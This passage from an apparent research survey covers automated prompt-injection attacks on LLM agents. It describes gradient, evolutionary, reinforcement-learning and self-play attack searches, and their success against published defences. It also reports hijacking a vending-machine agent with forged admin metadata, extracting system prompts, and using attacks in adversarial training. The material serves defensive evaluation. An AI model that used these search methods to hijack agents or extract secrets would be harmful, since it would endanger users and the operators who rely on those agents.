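Attackers probably also adapt to the defences they meet, as the frequent obfuscation in LLMail-Inject suggests. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know which assistant will read it or how well defended that assistant is. The old methods now common on the web are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker would try against one well-defended application.

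## How programs search for unknown attacks

A program can do the trial and error of red-teaming much faster than people can. It writes an injected email, runs the assistant on it, measures how close the assistant came to obeying the injected instructions, and uses the result to write the next email. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks, including those that people carry out, as a loop of four steps: propose some candidates, score them, select the best, and update the method that produces the next ones.

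### One round of a search

Suppose a tester wants the email assistant to forward a message to an outside address. The attacking program drafts several emails and tests each in a fresh copy of the simulated mailbox. One has no effect. Another leads the assistant to open the right message, but it doesn't send the message anywhere. The program keeps that draft, then writes and tests variations of it.

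This works only if the score shows that the second draft was better. AgentDojo's check records only whether the message was sent, so both drafts would score zero, and the program would be guessing at random until a draft succeeded. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their search program the assistant's replies and had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. In other experiments, they used the probability that the target model assigned to the reply they wanted, which can rise long before the model gives that reply.

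A search can also raise its score without finding a meaningful attack. One of the defences Nasr and colleagues attacked was StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. The goal was to make the model output a certain phrase, and the attacking program learned to repeat that phrase many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised the score but revealed little about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

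### What guides the revision

Search methods differ mainly in how they use the result of one attempt to choose the next, and this determines how much access to the target they need.

| Method | What guides the next attempt | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The calculated effect of swapping one token for another | The model's weights |
| Evolutionary or tree search | The scores of earlier attempts | Replies, or any other feedback that can be scored |
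| A language model reading failures | The text of replies, tool calls and warnings | Replies |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards, which change the attacking model itself | Replies during training, and sometimes token probabilities |

A gradient shows how a small change in a model's input would change its output. The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), places a string of tokens *S* next to the attacker's request *I*. It calculates which token swaps should make a chosen reply *t* more likely, tries many of them, keeps the best and repeats. In an attack on an assistant with tools, *t* can be the opening words of a call to the tool that the attacker wants. The program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

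*L*(attack) = −log Pr[*t* | a context containing *I* ⊕ *S*]

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, extended this to assistants protected by a detector. They added a second quantity, *L*(detect), which falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless, and minimized a weighted sum of the two:

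*L*(joint) = α *L*(attack) + (1 − α) *L*(detect)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the search favours hijacking the model over avoiding detection. LLMail-Inject's participants faced the same trade-off when they wrote emails by hand.

Gradient searches take a lot of computation. The original version of GCG took 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Gradient searches are also unreliable, according to Nasr and colleagues, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model.

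An evolutionary search, which doesn't need access to the model's weights, keeps a pool of attacks, alters the better ones and discards the worse ones. The version that Nasr and colleagues used sorts its pool by length and diversity and keeps the best attack of each kind, so that variations of one early success don't fill the pool. A language model receives a few past attacks with their scores and writes eight new ones. A tree search instead branches out from a promising draft and abandons branches that score poorly.

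The attacker can also be a language model that reads the result of each attempt and writes a new attack. It can use information that a numerical score leaves out, such as a detector's explanation for blocking a page. In practice, this method overlaps with evolutionary search, because a language model now usually writes the new candidates there too.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of attacks on the same task, compares each attack's reward with the group's average, and makes the model more likely to write attacks like those that scored above average. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, the attacker had 32 sessions on each case, with five attempts in each. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that developers can also train a single attacker across many tasks instead of optimizing a separate string for each. This training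 takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then write attacks for tasks that were not in its training.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call an attacker adaptive if it knows how the defence works, revises its attack after each attempt, or does both. Someone who reads a filter's source code and writes one email to get past it is adaptive only in the first sense. AUTOPI is adaptive only in the second sense, because Damianakis and Psounis don't tell it which defences are in place.

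An experiment by Nasr and colleagues separates the effect of revising attacks from the effect of knowing how the defence works. It tested a defence called MELON, which runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize the outside text. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags it. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, an evolutionary search that revised its attacks without any information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. A search given a full description of MELON succeeded in 95%.

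Knowledge of the defence mattered more in the gradient attacks by Zhan and colleagues. The defences they tested included a filter that discards improbable text and a step that paraphrases outside text before the assistant reads it. The table compares strings optimized against an undefended assistant with strings optimized against the defence, on two small models.

| Defence | Model | ASR, string optimized without the defence | ASR, string optimized against the defence |
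|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both defences target the gibberish that ordinary gradient searches tend to produce. Attacks written by a language model are already fluent, so designing them to evade these defences probably helps less.

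### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed attacks or general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work.

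| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | Evolutionary search | 95% or more |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Evolutionary search | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
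| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
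| MELON | Compares two runs of the assistant | Evolutionary search | 95% |

The tests used different benchmarks and models, so the rows are not a ranking. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, so only ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that settle the assistant's plan before it reads any outside text, because injected text could not have succeeded in most of the cases they chose.

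The contrast with fixed attacks is clearest for Meta SecAlign. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's stock attack, while the search achieved a 96% success rate in the same environment.

The highest rates also depend on which model the defence protects. Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases with several models, and the detector results in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. AgentDojo's stock attack never succeeded on it, with or without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Defences that looked almost useless on other models may therefore have helped GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search would have raised these rates.

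PIGuard stopped more attacks than ProtectAI's classifier, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of legitimate tasks with either defence, compared with 74% without one.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AgentDojo scenarios through a web page that showed them the assistant's tool calls, and they beat every challenge. They did not know the model's name or whether a defence was in place, so they were adaptive only in that they revised their attacks.

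People in the competition and the evolutionary search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many participants attacked each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. One automated search is therefore roughly equivalent to one good red-teamer, and a crowd of people is likely to find attacks that it misses.

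As in LLMail-Inject, the success rate per submission partly reflects where participants focused their effort. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it, although the detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack.

### How much the search contributes

To tell how much a search helped, the tester needs to compare its success rate with that of a fixed attack against the same defence.

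*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that browse the web for a user. An attacker places a pop-up on an ordinary site that shows a routine-looking instruction, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's button leads to the attacker's page or starts a download, but its destination appears only in the page's code. The attack succeeds if the agent downloads the file, grants a permission or types something into the attacker's sign-in form.

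The attacker was a language model that had a description of the defence. It could revise the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defence's feedback. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attack's average success rate was about 92% for both kinds of agent.

Most of that success came from the original pop-ups. Before any revision, they succeeded 92% of the time on undefended screenshot agents and 89% on the other undefended agents. Averaged over all the defences, they succeeded 78% and 81% of the time, so the search added 14 and 11 points. The search had little to improve because most of the defences had hardly reduced the success of the original pop-ups.

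The search greatly increased the attacks' success rate where a defence had been working. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, held the original pop-ups to a 24% success rate on screenshot agents, and the search raised this to 78%. Against a defence that gives the agent examples of suspicious pop-ups, the rate rose from 37% to 70%. SnapGuard had raised nearly all of its alarms because of how visually simple the pages were, which is a poor indicator of whether a page is malicious.

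Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. It then stopped all the original pop-ups, but the share of harmless pop-ups it flagged rose from about 1% to 39% with screenshots alone and 77% when it also had the page's text.

The search contributed more in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. They took 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and attacked eight defences one at a time: three detectors, four changes to the prompt or the outside text, and one form of adversarial training. The optimized attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. On Llama3-8B, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defence, so testing with them gave almost no evidence of whether the defences worked. ProtectAI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks on both Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, but only 1% of the optimized ones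 on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Llama3-8B.

These results come from two small models whose weights the attacker could read. Zhan and colleagues note that they did not test combinations of defences and that their strings controlled only the assistant's first action. When a theft needed two actions, the search did little to make the second more likely.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

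A search usually starts afresh for each case, but OpenAI trains attackers that keep what they learn from one case to the next. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort, which started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model.

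GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. Each round starts with a task for the defender, such as answering a question about the user's calendar. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an event description, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. Programs and language models check that the attack uses only text an outsider could control, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task, and the training program updates both.

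As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender learned to resist its attacks and recover when the attacker found a new kind. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was learning more than how to beat its latest opponent.

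An attacker trained against a single defender often learned only a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues added more defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. The attacker had apparently learned to look for each defender's particular weakness.

They also found that, with the same number of queries to the defender, an attacker succeeded more often when it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next than when it wrote all its attempts at once. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

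Wallace and colleagues then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did best. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used made-up metadata to pose as a trusted administrator.

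OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red then succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. Because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often than GPT-Red did.

### Attempt budgets

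An attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets in each test case, the *k* in ASR@*k*. For 100 independent emails that each have a 1% chance of success, ASR@100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A report that gave either the 1% or the 63% without the budget would mislead its readers.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some cases are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed in 2% of the cases and that no attempt succeeds in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts would break only about 2% of the cases. More generally, if an attempt on case *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the expected result is

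ASR@*k* = 1 − average over *i* of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

This is never higher than the figure a tester would get by treating every case as average. Revising the attack between attempts can raise the figure, because an attacker that learns from 99 failures may have a much better than 1% chance on its hundredth attempt.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, show how much the budget can matter. They put three secrets in a system prompt and tested direct injection by having a program try to extract them from the position of an ordinary user. The program used an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote ten attacks per round. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The study ran 20,000 attacks across nine configurations: no defence, six single defences, all the defences combined,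 and the combination without its output filter.

With no defence, the secrets leaked almost at once. The table shows how long five of the single defences lasted before a serious leak, usually of all three secrets.

| Defence | Round of the serious leak | Attacks by then, about |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 | 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
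| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

None of these five had suffered a serious leak after 250 attacks, so a tester who stopped there would have missed all five leaks. For most of each search, scores stayed near zero except when an attack occasionally leaked fragments of the instructions. They then jumped to the level of a serious leak in a single round, so a long run of failed attacks was poor evidence that the search had nothing left to find. The order of the defences may be partly luck, since another search could have found a serious leak earlier or later.

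Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations with a filter that blocks replies containing pieces of the system prompt. The filter looks for exact pieces of the prompt, and the scoring program also counts only exact matches, ignoring capitalization. If a reply gave away a secret in an altered form, both the filter and the scoring program could miss it. The test therefore shows that the filter blocks verbatim leaks, but gives little evidence about other ways of getting a secret out.

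The combination without the output filter held up better than the study's summary suggests. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks on it leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.1 out of 1, too low to include any of the secrets. Deep and colleagues nevertheless write that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools of the kind the paper recommends.

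The number of attempts an attacker gets is also hard to compare across studies. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten runs of a web agent per page and Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search 800 queries, while GCG's 256,000 trials are quick calculations on a single string. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red may need few attempts on a new target, but only because it made a vast number during training. For this reason, Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers by the total computation they use, including training.

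In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the evolutionary search usually made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries. They suspect that running several searches in parallel would make better use of a large number of queries than running one long search.

### Does the attacker have an unfair advantage?

Many of these attackers have advantages that a stranger sending an email would not. Zhan and colleagues gave theirs the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues gave theirs the detectors' confidence scores. Almost all of them could fail hundreds of times without consequence, while a real attacker might be noticed after a few suspicious emails. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test inflates success rates compared with real attacks, because it leaves out the protections a finished product puts around the model.

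The usual reply is that such a test looks for weaknesses and does not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing rule in computer security and assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of one attacker. They add that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors is not secure in the way that encryption is. Damianakis and Psounis also say that their results do not estimate the risk in everyday use or set a limit on what other attackers could do.

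This is a good reply as long as readers interpret the numbers correctly. An attack success rate of 95% after a search means that the tester found a working attack in 95% of the cases. It does not mean that 95% of malicious emails will succeed, and it does not show which of two defences would prevent more harm over the next year. A detector that fails against such a search may still stop most of the crude injections now found on the web, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for that purpose.

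Some of the attacker's privileges are also easier to obtain than they seem. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the vending machine, and an attacker can practise on a different model from the target. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them unchanged on two others protected by the same defences. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%. Attacks do not always transfer, however, as the nine-defender test of GPT-Red showed.

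Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, present IntentGuard, a defence that has the model list the instructions it intends to follow and traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from outside text, IntentGuard either alerts the user or hides the passage and runs the model again. Kang and colleagues tested it against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. On a web-browsing benchmark, IntentGuard cut the success rate of one such attack from 100% to 8.5% on the model Qwen3-32B, and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20B.

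That is better evidence than a low score on a fixed attack set, but the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. Most defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong in their developers' own tests. A failed search shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find a weakness.

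## Whether a search found new techniques, and what retraining on them achieves

A program can hijack an assistant thousands of times with a single trick. Suppose a program attacks the email assistant in 1,000 test cases and succeeds in 900, always by claiming that an auditor needs the messages. Its ASR is 90%, but the assistant's owner has learned about only one weakness, and nothing about whether encoded requests or forged role labels would also work.

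A search that rewards only success can keep repeating a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis found a lot of repetition when they ran three recent attacking programs in AgentDojo. One of them, Climbing the Hill (CtH), uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against increasingly resistant targets. Over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority, about as many presented the attacker's request as a step in the user's task, and 95% included an argument that the assistant was obliged to comply. Another, PIMiner, builds a library of strategies before it attacks. Its three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes.

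The search with the highest attack success rate (ASR) may not find the most vulnerabilities, so choosing a search by its ASR can be a mistake. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with ASPIRE, an automated red-teaming system that also counts the distinct vulnerabilities it finds. A search that only refined earlier attacks had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81.

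### Why wording is a poor measure of variety

The obvious remedy is to reward the program for writing attacks that differ from each other. RL-Hammer, another attacking program trained by reinforcement learning, can be given such a reward, based on how few phrases two attacks share or how far apart a sentence encoder places them. According to *PIPETTE*, RL-Hammer's developers found that it could earn this reward while repeating the same trick, by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start.

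Wording can also make attacks look more alike than they are. Two emails that ask the assistant to send money to the same account share an account number, an amount and a verb, even if one claims authority and the other imitates an error message. The PIAtlas clustering experiment had a similar problem, because each benchmark's writing style affected the clusters more than attack technique did.

### Technique coverage

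Technique coverage is the share of listed techniques for which a tester has found at least one working attack. If *T* is the list, then

coverage = (number of techniques in *T* that appear in a successful attack) / (number of techniques in *T*)

The program that succeeded 900 times by invoking an auditor would score 1 out of 34 on the PIAtlas list, or about 3%. Damianakis and Psounis also calculate the shares of classes and sub-techniques found. Changing the capital letters in an attack doesn't raise any of these scores, because the technique is still the same.

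Coverage matters here for the same reason it matters in benchmarks. An attacker can use whichever class of attack the application resists least, so leaving classes out of a test can only make the application look more robust than it is.

Even an adaptive search can miss attacks that are available to it. Damianakis and Psounis cite figures from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular form of structural spoofing. The general attacker was free to use that technique too.

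Coverage is only a rough substitute for measuring the worst class. It counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 500 times. It also counts only successes, so it doesn't distinguish a technique that the tester tried thoroughly without success from one the tester never tried. Reporting the success rate and number of attempts for each class would fix both problems. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that researchers publish results by class alongside the overall attack success rate.

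### A sweep through the list

AUTOPI deliberately tries to cover the list. In each AgentDojo case, it starts with the benchmark's stock attack. If that fails, a language model receives the user task, the injection task, and the definition of one sub-technique, usually with an example. The model writes one short line that uses the sub-technique to make the attacker's request. AUTOPI tests the line on the assistant and repeats the process with the next sub-technique until it has tried all 132.

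AUTOPI then returns to the lines that failed. The same language model, now acting as a judge, reads what the assistant did and gives a reason for each failure, such as that the assistant treated the line as data. The model uses the reasons to write up to three new versions of each line, keeping the sub-technique. The most attempts a case can take is

1 + 132 × (1 + 3) = 529

The search normally stops at the first success. In one case, the user wanted the assistant to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the attacker wanted it to send the colleague a phishing link instead. The seventh attempt, which worked, imitated an error message saying that the summary was unavailable and the assistant should send the link.

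Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with CtH, PIMiner and AutoDojo in attacks on Qwen3.6-35B. AutoDojo uses a language model to revise attacks, without any training beforehand.

| Attacker | Trained beforehand | ASR | Techniques covered (of 34) | Sub-techniques covered (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's stock attack | No | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AUTOPI, first sweep only | No | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
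| AUTOPI, sweep and new versions | No | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AUTOPI, revising only the stock attack | No | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | Yes | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | No | 62.2% (no office workspace) | 21 | 38 |

CtH succeeded on about twice as many cases as AUTOPI's full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. When AUTOPI only revised the stock attack, it had a higher attack success rate than in its full sweep but covered fewer techniques, and 99% of its successful attacks kept at least one of the stock attack's techniques.

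Test conditions differ between the table's columns, giving different attackers an advantage. For the success rates, most attackers had the same computing budget as the full sweep, including any training. The first sweep used about a third of that budget, and AutoDojo used about three times its share. AutoDojo also skipped the office workspace, the hardest part of the benchmark. The coverage figures for the three rivals come from longer runs, so AUTOPI's lead there is not due to stopping them early.

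No program found every technique that worked. Six techniques, including encoding, switching languages and fiction, succeeded only in the full sweep. Splitting up the request, rewording it and appealing to emotion succeeded only for a rival program. AUTOPI also tried these three, but in many cases it had already succeeded and stopped before reaching them.

### Does the score favour the sweep?

AUTOPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas list, and its creators, who also created PIAtlas, score the attacks against the same list. A high score could therefore reflect the scoring rather than real variety. Damianakis and Psounis tried to rule this out by labelling every program's successful attacks in the same way. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attack without being told which program had written it or which technique it was meant to use. A label counted if at least two runs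 assigned it. Only 78% of the sweep's successes were labelled with the technique AUTOPI had asked for, so the labels do not simply repeat its instructions.

The programs were also compared at equal numbers of successes, because a program with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI's full sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and CtH 16.5, which reduces AUTOPI's lead from nine techniques to 2.5. In cases where the stock attack had failed, the lead was larger, at 26.0 techniques against PIMiner's 20.8.

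The third check, which didn't use PIAtlas, removed the attacker's request from each text and measured how far apart two sentence encoders placed the results. AUTOPI and PIMiner scored almost the same with one encoder, and PIMiner was ahead with the other. When the stock attack's successes were left out, AUTOPI was ahead with both. This modestly supports AUTOPI, but wording can distort this kind of measure.

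On IPI Arena, the order reversed. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and AUTOPI 8.8. PIMiner's successful attacks combined about five techniques each, compared with fewer than two for AUTOPI. The coverage figure counts every technique in a successful attack, so it may include some that contributed nothing. A tester could identify these by removing one technique at a time and rerunning the attack.

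AUTOPI requests only techniques from a fixed list, and the labels come from the same list, so the score couldn't reveal a new technique even if every label were correct. A score of 34 out of 34 wouldn't be evidence that no other techniques exist. By the definition used here, the attacks behind AUTOPI's 31 techniques are new strings and often new templates, but they all use known techniques. AUTOPI discovers which known techniques work on a particular assistant, and a developer can use that information.

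Coverage is also hard to interpret when a model resists most attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AUTOPI's full sweep broke 6 of 97 cases and covered nine of 34 techniques. The model may resist the other 25, or AUTOPI may have used them badly.

### From attacks to training data

Developers also use successful attacks for adversarial training. They usually run an attacking program against the undefended model in simulated tasks, save each attack that works, and train the model on those attacks. The program that succeeds most often seems the natural choice, since it will produce the most training data.

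*PIPETTE* tests this assumption by running RL-Hammer and a similar program, PISmith, on 560 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDyn. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

They then trained a copy of the model on each collection. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to repeat, with an injection present, the actions it took without one. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task itself and receives a reward:

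reward = *U* × (1 − *I*)

Here *U* is 1 if the model completes the user task and 0 otherwise, and *I* is 1 if it carries out the injection task. A model that refuses both tasks therefore scores 0.

The researchers attacked the trained models in 40 AgentDojo cases, using three methods that had not produced either collection of training attacks. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that forges the chat format. The others were adaptive searches, a tree search and an evolutionary search, with about 250 attempts per case. The highest attack success rate among the three methods against Qwen3-4B was 47.5% after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and 27.5% after the same training on RL-Hammer's smaller collection.

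Each of the 40 cases counts for 2.5 percentage points, so these rates represent 19 successes and 11. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, and repeated both kinds of training with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's collection gave a worse result in two of these three additional comparisons and a better one in the third, but the differences were only one or two cases. The evidence that a more successful attacker can produce worse training data therefore depends heavily on one comparison.

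When nobody was attacking, the Qwen model trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of user tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 54.6%. The second model may have resisted more attacks partly because it did less overall. The experiment still shows that training on thousands of additional successful attacks doesn't guarantee a safer model.

### Rewarding an attack for being new

The researchers suspected that PISmith had reused a few strategies across many tasks. To measure variety in strategy rather than wording, they had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the assistant, without mentioning the particular task. A program then broke these explanations into 32 recurring components, such as pretending that the current task is finished or presenting the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.

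Another language model gives each new attack an explainability score, *E*, from 0 to 1, based on how fully the existing components explain it. A paraphrase of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy should score near 0.

The researchers applied this measure to ChatInject's attacks, which neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had seen. If RL-Hammer kept discovering new strategies, its growing collection should have explained these attacks better over time. On Qwen3-4B, its score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two rounds, although it kept finding attacks that worked.

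PIPETTE, the researchers' own program, turns the score into a reward. If *S* is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the reward for novelty is

*N* = *S* × (1 − *E*)

An attack must succeed to earn this reward, so the program gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work. It also receives the usual reward for success, which has twice the weight. Every 25 training steps, the program adds newly found strategies to its list of components, so it can't collect the reward for one strategy indefinitely. It keeps the old ones on the list so that it can't collect the reward by cycling between a few strategies. OpenAI's GPT-Red and Google's red-teaming program also have incentives to vary their attacks.

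PIPETTE's collection eventually scored about 0.60 on the ChatInject attacks. The table shows the worst ASR after each kind of training and the number of attacks in each collection.

| Model | Training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
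| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row, and that consistency is more convincing than any single difference. But its collections were also the largest, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. *PIPETTE* says that the researchers had not checked the explainability score against human judgments and had not established that low variety was the only cause of the earlier gap.

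Attacks succeeded least often after supervised fine-tuning, but this training often damaged the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut benign utility from 40.2% to about 16% with either of the older attack collections, and to 29.9% with PIPETTE's collection.

### Training the model to check the user's request

PIPETTE's own training method is designed to avoid this damage. Before acting, the model has to check in its reasoning whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task, and whether every planned tool call serves something the user asked for. In the email assistant, a message can supply an address for a reply that the user requested, but it can't authorize a new email. A judge model rewards reasoning that includes both checks.

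The method also gives feedback on individual tokens. Because the developer knows where the injection is during training, the program can calculate how likely each token in the model's reply would be if the model had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it receive a bonus, and the others receive a penalty. This lets the program correct the point where the model went wrong instead of marking the whole attempt as a failure.

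The next table shows the ASR of the two adaptive searches on 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, another training method | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
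| gpt-oss-20b | Its developer's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Benign utility stayed close to its original level. On Qwen3.6-27B, it was 93.8% before training and 92.8% after. The results on Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-20b are the most informative because the searches had hijacked the original models so often. The 0% on Llama is less informative because the undefended model was already hard to hijack. Also, zero successes in 40 independent cases would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

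The 40 cases were hard for a defender, since the researchers chose them from cases where a fixed attack had already hijacked undefended Qwen3-4B. But the attacker was relatively weak, a model with 4 billion parameters whose prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE worked. The training tasks came from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. They differed from the test tasks, but some of the tools were the same and some of the attackers' goals were similar. PIPETTE may do worse against a stronger attacker or in an unrelated application.

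### When training on attacks makes a model easier to hijack

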